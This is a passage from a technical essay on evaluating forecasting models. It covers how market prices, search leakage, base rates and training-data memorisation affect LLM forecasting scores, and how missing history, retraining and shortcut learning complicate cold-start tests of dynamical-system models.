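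Murphy reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. The last column converts the index back to Brier scores.

| What the system receives | AIA Forecaster, Brier score | Murphy's system, Brier Index | Murphy's system, Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 0.116 | 67.8 | 0.104 |
| Price, no search | 0.103 | – | – |
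| Search, no price | 0.085 | 77.1 | 0.052 |
| Search and price | 0.075 | 84.2 | 0.025 |
| Price alone, copied | 0.097 | 81.5 | 0.034 |

With the price, the AIA Forecaster had a lift of 0.22 over copying, and Murphy's system had a lift of 0.27. Without it, the AIA Forecaster's lift fell to 0.12, and Murphy's system did much worse than copying, with a lift of −0.53. A reader could not tell from the 84.2 alone that most of the system's accuracy was available from a single number in its prompt.

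The score of 77.1 may even overstate how well Murphy's system forecasts without the market price. The system has a tool that fetches the past 60 days of prices from Polymarket and Manifold, the two markets that supplied 170 of the 200 questions. According to the results, the tools were switched on in this run. If they included the price history, the test withheld the price only from the prompt, much as UniAD kept the car's motion in its perception stage. However, the system doesn't seem to have benefited, because removing all such tools raised its score to 79.1.

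The advantage over copying is also uncertain. In the April 2026 version of the paper, the full system with recalibrated probabilities scored 85.2 on market questions, significantly above the 81.5 for copying. In a later version, the system scored 83.8, and the difference from copying was no longer significant. The system still beat a baseline without a language model overall, mainly because of the dataset questions.

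Alur and colleagues conclude that the price largely makes up for poor search, which could explain why earlier studies found no benefit from searching. Their figures give this only limited support, because search lowered the Brier score almost as much with the price (0.028) as without it (0.031).

### The leaderboard in April 2026

ForecastBench now ranks systems by an adjusted Brier Index, which accounts for the difficulty of each question. For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price, so a system can gain on these questions only by beating the price.

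On 20 April 2026, the superforecasters' median had the highest score, 70.9. An ensemble from the company Cassi scored 67.9, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.20 each scored 67.8. Gemini received the crowd forecast and answered in a single step without searching.

Murphy calculated how a baseline with no language model would score on the late-2025 questions. The baseline copies the market price for market questions and uses the past frequency of similar events for dataset questions. It scored 67.7, compared with 68.7 for Cassi and 71.0 for Murphy's own system. Murphy's system scored about the same as the superforecasters, at 70.9, but the superforecasters answered different questions.

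### Whether a forecast adds to the price

A forecast can be less accurate than the price and still contain information that the price lacks. To test for this, Alur and colleagues combined the two as

w · forecast + (1 − w) · price

and chose the weight w, between 0 and 1, that gave the lowest Brier score. If F and M are the Brier scores of the forecast and the price, and C is the average product of their errors, the combination scores

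w²F + 2w(1 − w)C + (1 − w)²M

Giving the forecast a little weight improves on the price whenever C is smaller than M. A forecast that is less accurate than the price can still help if its errors are different enough from the price's.

They ran the test on the 76 ForecastBench questions and on MarketLiquid, their own set of 1,610 questions. The combined scores use weights fitted without the question being scored.

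| Questions | Forecast | Price | Weight on the forecast (95% interval) | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ForecastBench, market | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |
| MarketLiquid | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |

On ForecastBench, adding the price made the forecast slightly worse. On MarketLiquid, the price beat the model's forecast, but combining them beat both. The published figures imply a C of about 0.096, below the price's 0.111.

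The quality of the prices probably explains much of the difference. MarketLiquid contains only markets on politics, economics and technology that were open for at least a week and had at least 5,000 contracts traded. ForecastBench also includes forecasting platforms and a play-money market, and its freeze values are ten days old when the forecasts are due. If the AIA Forecaster could search the news from those ten days, its information was newer than the price it was compared with.

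Another possible explanation for the ForecastBench result is that the forecast in the regression already included the market price. That forecast scored 0.075, the same as the version of the system that received the price, while the version without the price scored 0.085. If so, adding the price again could hardly help. With only 76 questions in the sample, the interval is also wide enough that the price could deserve more than half the weight.

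The MarketLiquid result is better supported, but its 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each used on five dates. Forecasts for the same market share an outcome, so the sample contains less independent evidence than 1,610 separate markets would.

### Prices and answers in search results

A model that searches the web can find the market price even when the prompt leaves it out. Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets, but a search can still return a news story that quotes the odds.

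In a backtest, search can also return the answer. A page dated before the event may contain a later update, and a search for analysis of a company's shares may return their later price. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained such information. To test the effect, they set the forecast to 50% on every question that had at least five suspicious results. The Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so the leaks they could detect made little difference.

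Even a small share of leaked results can affect many questions. In Murphy's audit of one question set, a second language model flagged 1.5% of the results that had passed the filters, and these affected 14 of the 76 questions that involved a web search. When Murphy deliberately let the system search past the cutoff date, its market score rose to about 91, compared with 84.2 for the ordinary version given the market price.

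In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ruled out leaked answers by having their system forecast open markets, without access to the price. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, where lower is better. The market price scored 0.111. With so few markets, the difference between 0.100 and 0.111 could easily be chance. The 0.361 is worse than always answering 50%, but without search the model knew nothing about recent events, so this score reflects missing information and may not reflect poor reasoning.

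### Base rates

A model that receives only the question can still use base rates, meaning how often events of a given kind happen. In Murphy's market questions, 12.5% of the events happened, so always forecasting 12.5% would score 0.109. Without search or the price, the language model scored 0.104, which is hardly better.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without giving them the market price or search results. On questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), only 11% to 15% below the 0.216 scored by always forecasting the base rate. The smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.234, worse than the base rate, and the larger one was statistically indistinguishable from it.

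Some dataset questions are even easier to answer this way. Murphy notes that, in the test set, the answer was always no to questions about whether a vaccine for a given disease would exist within a few months, and always yes to questions about whether a swimmer would still hold a world record. A model needs some general knowledge to recognise these patterns, but no knowledge of current events.

### Outcomes seen in training

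The outcome of an event that a language model is asked to forecast may already be in its training data. A question settled before the model's *training cutoff*, the date when those data end, may therefore test memory rather than forecasting.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models 254 questions from the play-money market Manifold, without giving them search or the market price. The models did better on questions settled before their cutoffs than on later ones. GPT-5.2, for example, was right on 78% of the earlier questions and 51% of the later ones. Among models with enough earlier questions to compare, the difference ranged from 5 to 26 percentage points.

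This also distorted comparisons between models. On the original 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than that of ten large ones. On the 94 questions settled after every model's stated cutoff, the difference was only 8.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth.

The drop may partly reflect a lack of recent information, not only the absence of memorised answers. A model trained on data up to August has information about July, which helps with a question settled in August even if the outcome wasn't in its training data. For later questions, it lacks equally recent information. To account for this, Douven compared each model with the market price on the date of that model's cutoff. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

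Li and colleagues found no such drop. All four Claude models scored slightly better on questions settled from 30 June 2025 than on those settled before 2025. However, the two periods contain different questions, so easier questions in the later period could have hidden a loss. The June boundary is also too early for three of the four models, whose cutoffs the paper lists as between July 2025 and January 2026. It does fall after the March 2025 cutoff of Claude Opus 4.1, whose score also improved, from 0.211 to 0.183.

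Cutoff dates are uncertain. Douven gives August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Li and colleagues give January 2026. If the later date is right, Sonnet's training data could have included the answers to some questions that Douven counted as safe.

### Why a forecaster should use the price

A good market price is evidence, so someone who needs the most accurate probability should let the model use it, just as a flood forecaster should use a working river gauge. Alur and colleagues accept this, but warn that access to prices can hide differences in forecasting ability, which matter most where no market exists.

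The tests with and without the price therefore measure different things. Someone who already has a market price needs to know whether the model with the price forecasts better than the price alone. Murphy's later results leave it unclear whether the system does. A company that wants to know whether its own supplier will deliver on time has no market price, so the test without the price is more relevant to it. Even that test may overstate how well a model would forecast the delivery, because events that attract many traders probably also get more news coverage for a model to find.

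## What passing or failing without history does and does not show

A cold-start score means little on its own, because the best possible score depends on which inputs the tester left in place. That best score is easy to calculate when the system follows a simple, known rule.

### The ceiling in a simple system

Take the system

x(t) = 0.95 · x(t−1) + u(t)

The forcing u averages zero and is independent from one step to the next, and the model observes it exactly. The river below the leaking bucket follows this equation, with x as the flow above or below its average. Substituting the equation into itself replaces past values of x with past forcing:

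x(t) = u(t) + 0.95 · u(t−1) + 0.95² · u(t−2) + …

Suppose a model has the exact law and receives the latest k values of u, but no past values of x. The terms it can't calculate add up to 0.95^k · x(t−k), and their variance is 0.95^(2k) times the variance of x. The forcing that the model did receive contains no information about these terms. So no predictor with these inputs can score above

R² = 1 − 0.95^(2k)

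This ceiling is 0.10 for one step of forcing, 0.87 for 20 steps and 0.99 for 45. The table compares the exact law with a wrong one that uses 0.80 instead of 0.95.

| What the model receives | R², exact law | R², wrong law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest forcing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Latest 5 steps of forcing | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Latest 20 steps of forcing | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Latest 45 steps of forcing | 0.99 | 0.54 |
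| Last value and latest forcing | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True value 20 steps ago and all forcing since | 1.00 | 0.55 |

A low cold-start score may therefore be the highest score possible. With five steps of forcing, the exact law scores 0.40, less than the wrong law scores with 20 steps. With one step, both laws make the same prediction, so the test can't distinguish them.

The warm start hardly distinguishes them either. The wrong law scores 0.98 there, because every prediction starts from a correct reading and the error has only one step to grow. The gap is large only when the models have to account for many steps, either from a long record of forcing or from a single true value 20 steps back.

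Slow systems need the longest records. Raising the ceiling to 0.90 takes 2 steps of forcing if the autocorrelation is 0.5, 23 steps if it is 0.95, and 115 steps if it is 0.99. Copying the last value also scores higher in these slow systems than in faster ones.

### Four explanations for a low score

A model may score badly without history because its remaining inputs lack the necessary information, it can't infer the state from them, it wasn't trained on such inputs, or it hasn't learned the mechanism.

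For most systems, nobody can calculate the ceiling by hand, but a tester can run the true simulator on the same inputs. Some systems do allow an exact calculation. In *Spatial Context or Memory?*, Kong (2026) studied fields, such as temperature along a line, measured by scattered, noisy sensors. For a linear field with random forcing, Kong could calculate the best possible forecast from any set of readings. The main type of trained network had errors 0.05% to 0.65% above this optimum, so nearly all of its error came from missing information.

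A simulator with the right equations doesn't always reach the best accuracy the available data allow, because it also has to estimate the state. *ForcingDAS* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned model with an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs many simulations and corrects them towards each new set of readings. The task was to reconstruct a swirling two-dimensional flow from noisy readings at 5% of its grid points, after ten complete frames. The filter used the exact equations, but its error was 0.108, compared with 0.071 for the learned model. Its corrections assume linear behaviour, and the resolution of its simulations introduced some error. If such a simulator fails along with the learned model, missing information is therefore a likely cause, but not the only possible one.

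If the inputs do contain the state, the model may still be unable to infer it. The video models that showed the lamp swinging correctly after two seconds of history but not from a single frame may be an example. The tester can check this explanation by supplying the true state once and letting the model run. In the table, this raises the exact law's score with 20 steps of forcing from 0.87 to 1.00, but raises the wrong law's score only from 0.54 to 0.55.

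In a system that oscillates, an error in the state can make a perfect rule look worse than no rule. Winkler and Stoll (2026), in *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions*, calculate the error of a forecast wave that has the right height and frequency but is out of step with the true one by an angle φ. Dividing its squared error by the variance of the wave gives

R² = 1 − 4 · sin²(φ/2)

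A flat line scores 0. A wave with the correct height and frequency scores 0 if it is a sixth of a cycle late, −1 if it is a quarter of a cycle late, and −3 if it is half a cycle late. A tester who suspects a timing error can score height and frequency separately from timing.

Unfamiliar inputs can lower the score even more. Suppose the average of x is three times its standard deviation, as it might be for a river that never runs dry, and a model applies the exact law to the last value and the latest forcing. If the tester replaces the last value with the average, the model scores 0.10, the highest score possible from the latest forcing alone. If the tester enters zero instead, the model scores −8.0, because it treats the zero as a real reading from an empty river.

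Many forecasting tests use zeros in this way. *TopoPrimer* (Zetlin, Moharreri and Safi, 2026) forecasts demand for newly launched items and gives every model 52 weeks of zeros as the item's history. It calls the results of classical and pretrained models at launch "null comparisons", because those models forecast from zeros alone. Predicting almost no demand after 52 zeros is sensible, since an item that nobody buys would have the same history. Jia and colleagues had a similar difficulty with FlowDAS, an earlier model with no cold-start mode, and filled its missing frames with random noise.

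A missing mechanism is the best explanation for a failure when the true simulator does well on the same inputs and the model was trained on such inputs but still predicts wrongly when started from the true state, as the video model of rocking blocks did. Even then, the result applies only to the conditions tested, because a model may have a rule that works for small swings and fails for large ones.

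### Removing history with and without retraining

To study which inputs a model relies on, researchers can either remove an input from the trained model or train a new model without it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues for retraining, because otherwise a fall in accuracy may come from the lost information or from inputs unlike any in the training data.

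Retraining solves that problem, but as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains, it means evaluating a model with new parameters instead of the original one. The score then shows what a model of this kind can learn from the remaining inputs, not what the original model had learned.

In the simple system, the two methods can give very different scores. Suppose a model receives the last value and 20 steps of forcing, but applies the exact law using only the last value and the latest forcing. Replacing the last value with the average lowers the model's score from 1.00 to 0.10. A model retrained without the last value can use all 20 steps and score 0.87.

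The score of 0.10 shows that the original model relied on the last value, but it does not show that the model had failed to learn the law. The score of 0.87 shows that the record of forcing contains most of the information needed for the prediction. That score would be the same even if the original model had merely copied the last value, so it is not evidence about that model.

A small loss after retraining is also ambiguous. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* gives two possible reasons: the removed input was uninformative, or another input contained the same information. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) suggests the second reason for one of its own results, since combinations of the remaining variables might replace most of the removed ones. Such redundancy is common in forecasting. In the simple system, for example, 45 steps of forcing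 replace the last value almost completely, so retraining without that value would cause almost no loss even if the original model had used nothing else. Similarly, the driving planner VAD used its cameras when trained without ego status, but hardly needed them when it had the car's speed.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) asks whether it is always necessary. One alternative is to train a single model with the history hidden at random, as Nearing and colleagues did with river gauges. The tester can then score the same trained model with and without history, because its training included examples with missing history. However, such training also pushes the model to learn from the other inputs, so the result doesn't apply to a model that always had its history in training.

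### High scores without the mechanism

A model can also pass a cold-start test for the wrong reasons, the simplest being that averages alone predict well. Suppose a series is the sum of x and a fixed seasonal cycle with four times the variance of x. A calendar of average values then scores 0.80 with no history or forcing, while a model given the exact law and the latest forcing scores only 0.82.

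The same arithmetic applies if the model knows which series it is forecasting and the series have very different averages. A model that has only memorized the average of each series then scores well, even though it has learned nothing about how any of them changes.

*AI-Bind* (Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues, 2021) reports a shortcut of this kind in models that predict whether a drug-like molecule will bind to a protein. Binding depends on the chemistry of both. But in the database BindingDB, many proteins and molecules have mostly positive or mostly negative records, so their names alone help predict binding.

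DeepPurpose, a leading model at the time, took a molecule's chemical structure and a protein's sequence as input and ranked binding pairs above non-binding ones with an AUROC of 0.85. A rule that used no chemistry and only counted the positive and negative records of each protein and molecule reached 0.86.

Chatterjee and colleagues then shuffled the chemical descriptions in the training data but kept the number of positive and negative records for each protein and molecule the same. DeepPurpose's test score didn't change. The model had apparently used the descriptions only as arbitrary labels to tell the proteins and molecules apart.

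Testing with new proteins but familiar molecules didn't reveal the problem, because both DeepPurpose and the counting rule still did well. When the proteins and molecules were both new, DeepPurpose fell to 0.60 and the counting rule to 0.50, the score for guessing. *AI-Bind*'s own model reached 0.75 on these new pairs, compared with 0.64 for DeepPurpose trained on the same, more balanced data. The *AI-Bind* model had first learned to describe molecules from 19.9 million compounds, without using their binding records.

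A river model can also use static terrain data to identify a basin and recall its usual flow, which is one reason to test on basins that were absent from training. In *TopoPrimer*, giving the network a new item's position among similar items reduced the error at launch by 26% to 27% compared with the same network without that information. This helps a retailer who needs a forecast, but the position reflects how demand for similar items has moved, not what causes demand.

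Pretrained models can also benefit from familiarity with a kind of series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested 13 forecasting methods on data from January 2026 onwards, after the release of every pretrained model tested, so none of the models could have memorised the data. The largest gain over the best classical method, a 28% lower error, was for weekly visits to Wikipedia pages. According to the developers of TimesFM, such counts make up most of its training data. On average, TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places above Chronos models on the Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places above them on the others.

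Familiarity with TimesFM's own training data probably explains only a small part of the 28%. Chronos-2's error on the weekly counts was just 3% larger than the best TimesFM model's, so both families of pretrained models achieved most of the gain. Some of it may come from what all of them learned about Wikipedia, but comparing the two families can't show this. TimesFM's error was only 11% lower than that of a stronger baseline, an LSTM trained on the series themselves.

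Another series from the same period can also leak the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on the German share index DAX through the COVID-19 crash. When used to forecast the American S&P 500 over the same weeks, the model can reproduce the shape of the crash without ever having been given that index. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but the effect could be large. In the simple system, a model that has memorised a series with a correlation of 0.9 with x can score 0.81 with neither history nor forcing. The climate emulator cBottle seems to have used sea-surface temperatures in a similar way.

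Direct overlap between training and test data is also common. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 data sets across 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. One data set, on Australian electricity demand, was used to train two of the models and to test two others on unseen data.

A test period that starts after all the training data ends prevents both kinds of leak. It doesn't remove the model's familiarity with this kind of series, because Wikipedia visits in 2026 follow much the same patterns as in earlier years. To remove that familiarity, the tester needs a kind of series that the model has not trained on.

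### When a forecast needs history

Sometimes only history contains the information a forecast needs. Suppose that unmeasured inputs account for half of the variance of the forcing in the simple system. Without history, no model can score above 0.50, however long its record of the measured forcing. A model given the last value and the latest measured forcing can score 0.95, because the last value includes the accumulated effect of the unmeasured inputs.

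Weather forecasting has this problem on a large scale. Jia and colleagues explain that each set of measurements covers only a small part of the atmosphere's state, and that earlier measurements can contain information about the rest. A forecaster given only the latest measurements lacks that information, whatever equations it uses.

Kong measured how much history helps when sensors see only part of a field. The networks forecast the field at one point from either one snapshot or the last eight snapshots of the sensors around it. The benefit depended on what a single snapshot left out:

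- **Noise:** on a linear field with very noisy sensors, eight readings from one sensor gave a better forecast than one reading from every sensor, probably because combining readings reduces the noise.
- **Gaps between sensors:** in a chaotic field described by the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the sensors were about as far apart as the features of the pattern. Eight readings from one sensor closed only a fifth of the gap between one sensor and all of them. Kong's explanation is that a sensor's past contains little information about what lies between sensors, though the fields also had different noise levels.
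- **Nothing:** in a strongly damped version of the chaotic field, with sensors at every grid point, seven extra snapshots removed less than 0.5% of the error. One snapshot already determined the state around the forecast point, and the rest of the error came from future forcing that no record of the past contains.

In the last of these fields, the latest snapshot already gives the model the state, so a model that loses no accuracy without history has passed only a weak test.

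The value of history also depended on whether the flow was stable. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation amplifies small disturbances, while Burgers flow, the other nonlinear flow Kong studied, damps them. With a small group of sensors in the unstable flow, eight snapshots removed 51% of the error one step ahead and 69% eight steps ahead. In Burgers flow, they removed a smaller share of the error at the longer range. When Kong added damping to the unstable flow, the difference between the two ranges shrank, and it vanished once the flow was no longer chaotic.

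Kong doubts that the growth of errors in the starting state explains this effect. Such growth would make a better starting state help more later on, but small disturbances grew by only about 10% over the eight steps, which Kong considers too little. Damping also left less error for history to remove. Kong therefore claims only that the effect is associated with instability. Even so, a tester should expect a loss of history to do different amounts of harm at different ranges, even to a model with the right rule.

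Winkler and Stoll compared a flow that effectively doesn't depend on its history with one that oscillates on its own. The first is a thin film of liquid between a polishing pad and a silicon wafer. The film adjusts to the moving surfaces in about 1.6 milliseconds, while the machine takes one second to reach its speed, so the current speed of the surfaces determines the flow. The second is the wake behind a cylinder, where vortices break away alternately from the two sides. The wake's position in this cycle depends on everything that has happened since the first vortex formed.

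Some of their models predicted the whole course of a flow at once, and others advanced step by step from their own output. On the film, the best one-shot model had an error of 2.7%, while every step-by-step model had an error of at least 13%. In the wake, the one-shot models kept at most about 3% of the oscillation's power, while the three best step-by-step models kept about 90%.

None of these models received measurements of the developed wake, but they all received the speed of the incoming flow over time, and the flow started near rest. The one-shot models therefore probably had enough information to determine the phase of the wake, and probably failed because the phase is very hard to calculate in a single pass.

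The amount of history a model needs also depends on the model. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *System-Anchored Knee Estimation for Low-Cost Context Window Selection in PDE Forecasting*, trained four types of network to simulate physical fields from 1 to 16 past states. They explain that the best number of past states depends on the physical system, the type of network and the goal of the rollout. The point where a network stops benefiting from more history therefore does not measure how long the system's own memory lasts.

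### Controls that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result when the tester changes one part of the test.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low score: no predictor has the information | Run the true simulator on the same inputs | The simulator also scores low |
| Low score: the model can't work out the state | Supply the true state once, then let the model run | The score recovers |
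| Low score: the inputs are unfamiliar | Retrain with history missing, or change the placeholder | The score recovers |
| Low score: no mechanism | Combine the three controls above | The simulator does well, but the model still fails |
| High score: averages or a calendar | Score a table of averages on the same cases | The table does about as well |
| High score: frequencies of entities | Shuffle the descriptions, then test on new entities | Shuffling changes nothing, but new entities lower the score |
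| High score: a familiar kind of series | Test on a kind of series absent from training | The model loses its lead |
| High score: a leak from a correlated series | Test on a period after all the training data | The score falls |
| High score: copying from the history that remains | Substitute a false history that ends in the same state | The forecast follows the false history |
| A gap between two arms that has nothing to do with history | Add a model that can't use history | Its score also differs between the arms |

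A recovery after retraining is hard to interpret, because the new model may have learned a mechanism that the old one lacked. Changing the placeholder for the missing history, for example from zero to the average, does not change the model.

The result also depends on whether the tester supplies the true state once or at every step. In *ProtocolMatch*, Wei, Wang and Ling (2026) forecast systems of interacting quantum particles. They trained some models on the full history of four particles, which takes 256 numbers per step, and others on a history in which all but 13 of these numbers were zero. In every comparison, the restricted history made forecasts worse when the researchers kept supplying true states, but better when the models ran on their own output. Wei and colleagues suggest that the additional numbers gave errors more ways to feed back into the forecast, but they did not test this.

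The same contrast appears within a single network that used only the latest state and the known outside inputs. When given true states, it beat persistence on every data set. When it ran on its own output, some of its forecasts for the four-particle system diverged, raising its average error on that system above 10³⁵. The same network can therefore appear to have learned the dynamics in one arm and nothing in the other.

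A false history is most informative when it leaves the state intact. In the simple system, raising the last value by 1 raises a copied forecast by 1 and the exact law's forecast by 0.95, so this change hardly separates them. To separate copying from the law, the tester can instead raise the latest forcing by 1, which raises the law's forecast by 1 and leaves the copied forecast unchanged. If the tester raises only the value before the last, the exact law's forecast stays the same, but the forecast of a model that extends the latest change falls by 1. The false lamp histories are better evidence about copying than the false speeds given to driving planners, because the lamp histories ended in the true final frame, while the false speeds changed the state itself.

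The last control in the table checks the test, not the model. In *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories*, Longarini, Rongoni and colleagues (2026) forecast the daily output of 440 solar installations as if each had just begun operating. All the models started with an artificial record of past output, calculated from the weather and a description of the installation. Every 15 days, the researchers extended this record with real readings in one arm and with the model's own forecasts in another.

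TabPFN-TS, the most accurate model when given real readings, had an average error of 0.51 kilowatt-hours a day per kilowatt of capacity with those readings and 1.03 with its own forecasts instead. Prophet, a classical model that doesn't adapt to the added record, had an error of 1.007 in both arms. The two arms were therefore equally difficult for a model that ignored the added record, so the gap for TabPFN-TS came from the readings.

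The quality of the artificial record also matters, and it matters most in the cold start. Longarini and colleagues calculated the record in two ways and conclude that the choice hardly matters. The choice changed the errors of the three best models by 2% or less when they had real readings, but by 8% to 14% when they did not.

TabPFN-TS's error doubled without real readings, but this is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned how sunshine affects solar power. It received the actual weather for the days it was forecasting, so the readings probably supplied facts about each site that the description left out, such as shade from a tree or a faulty panel.
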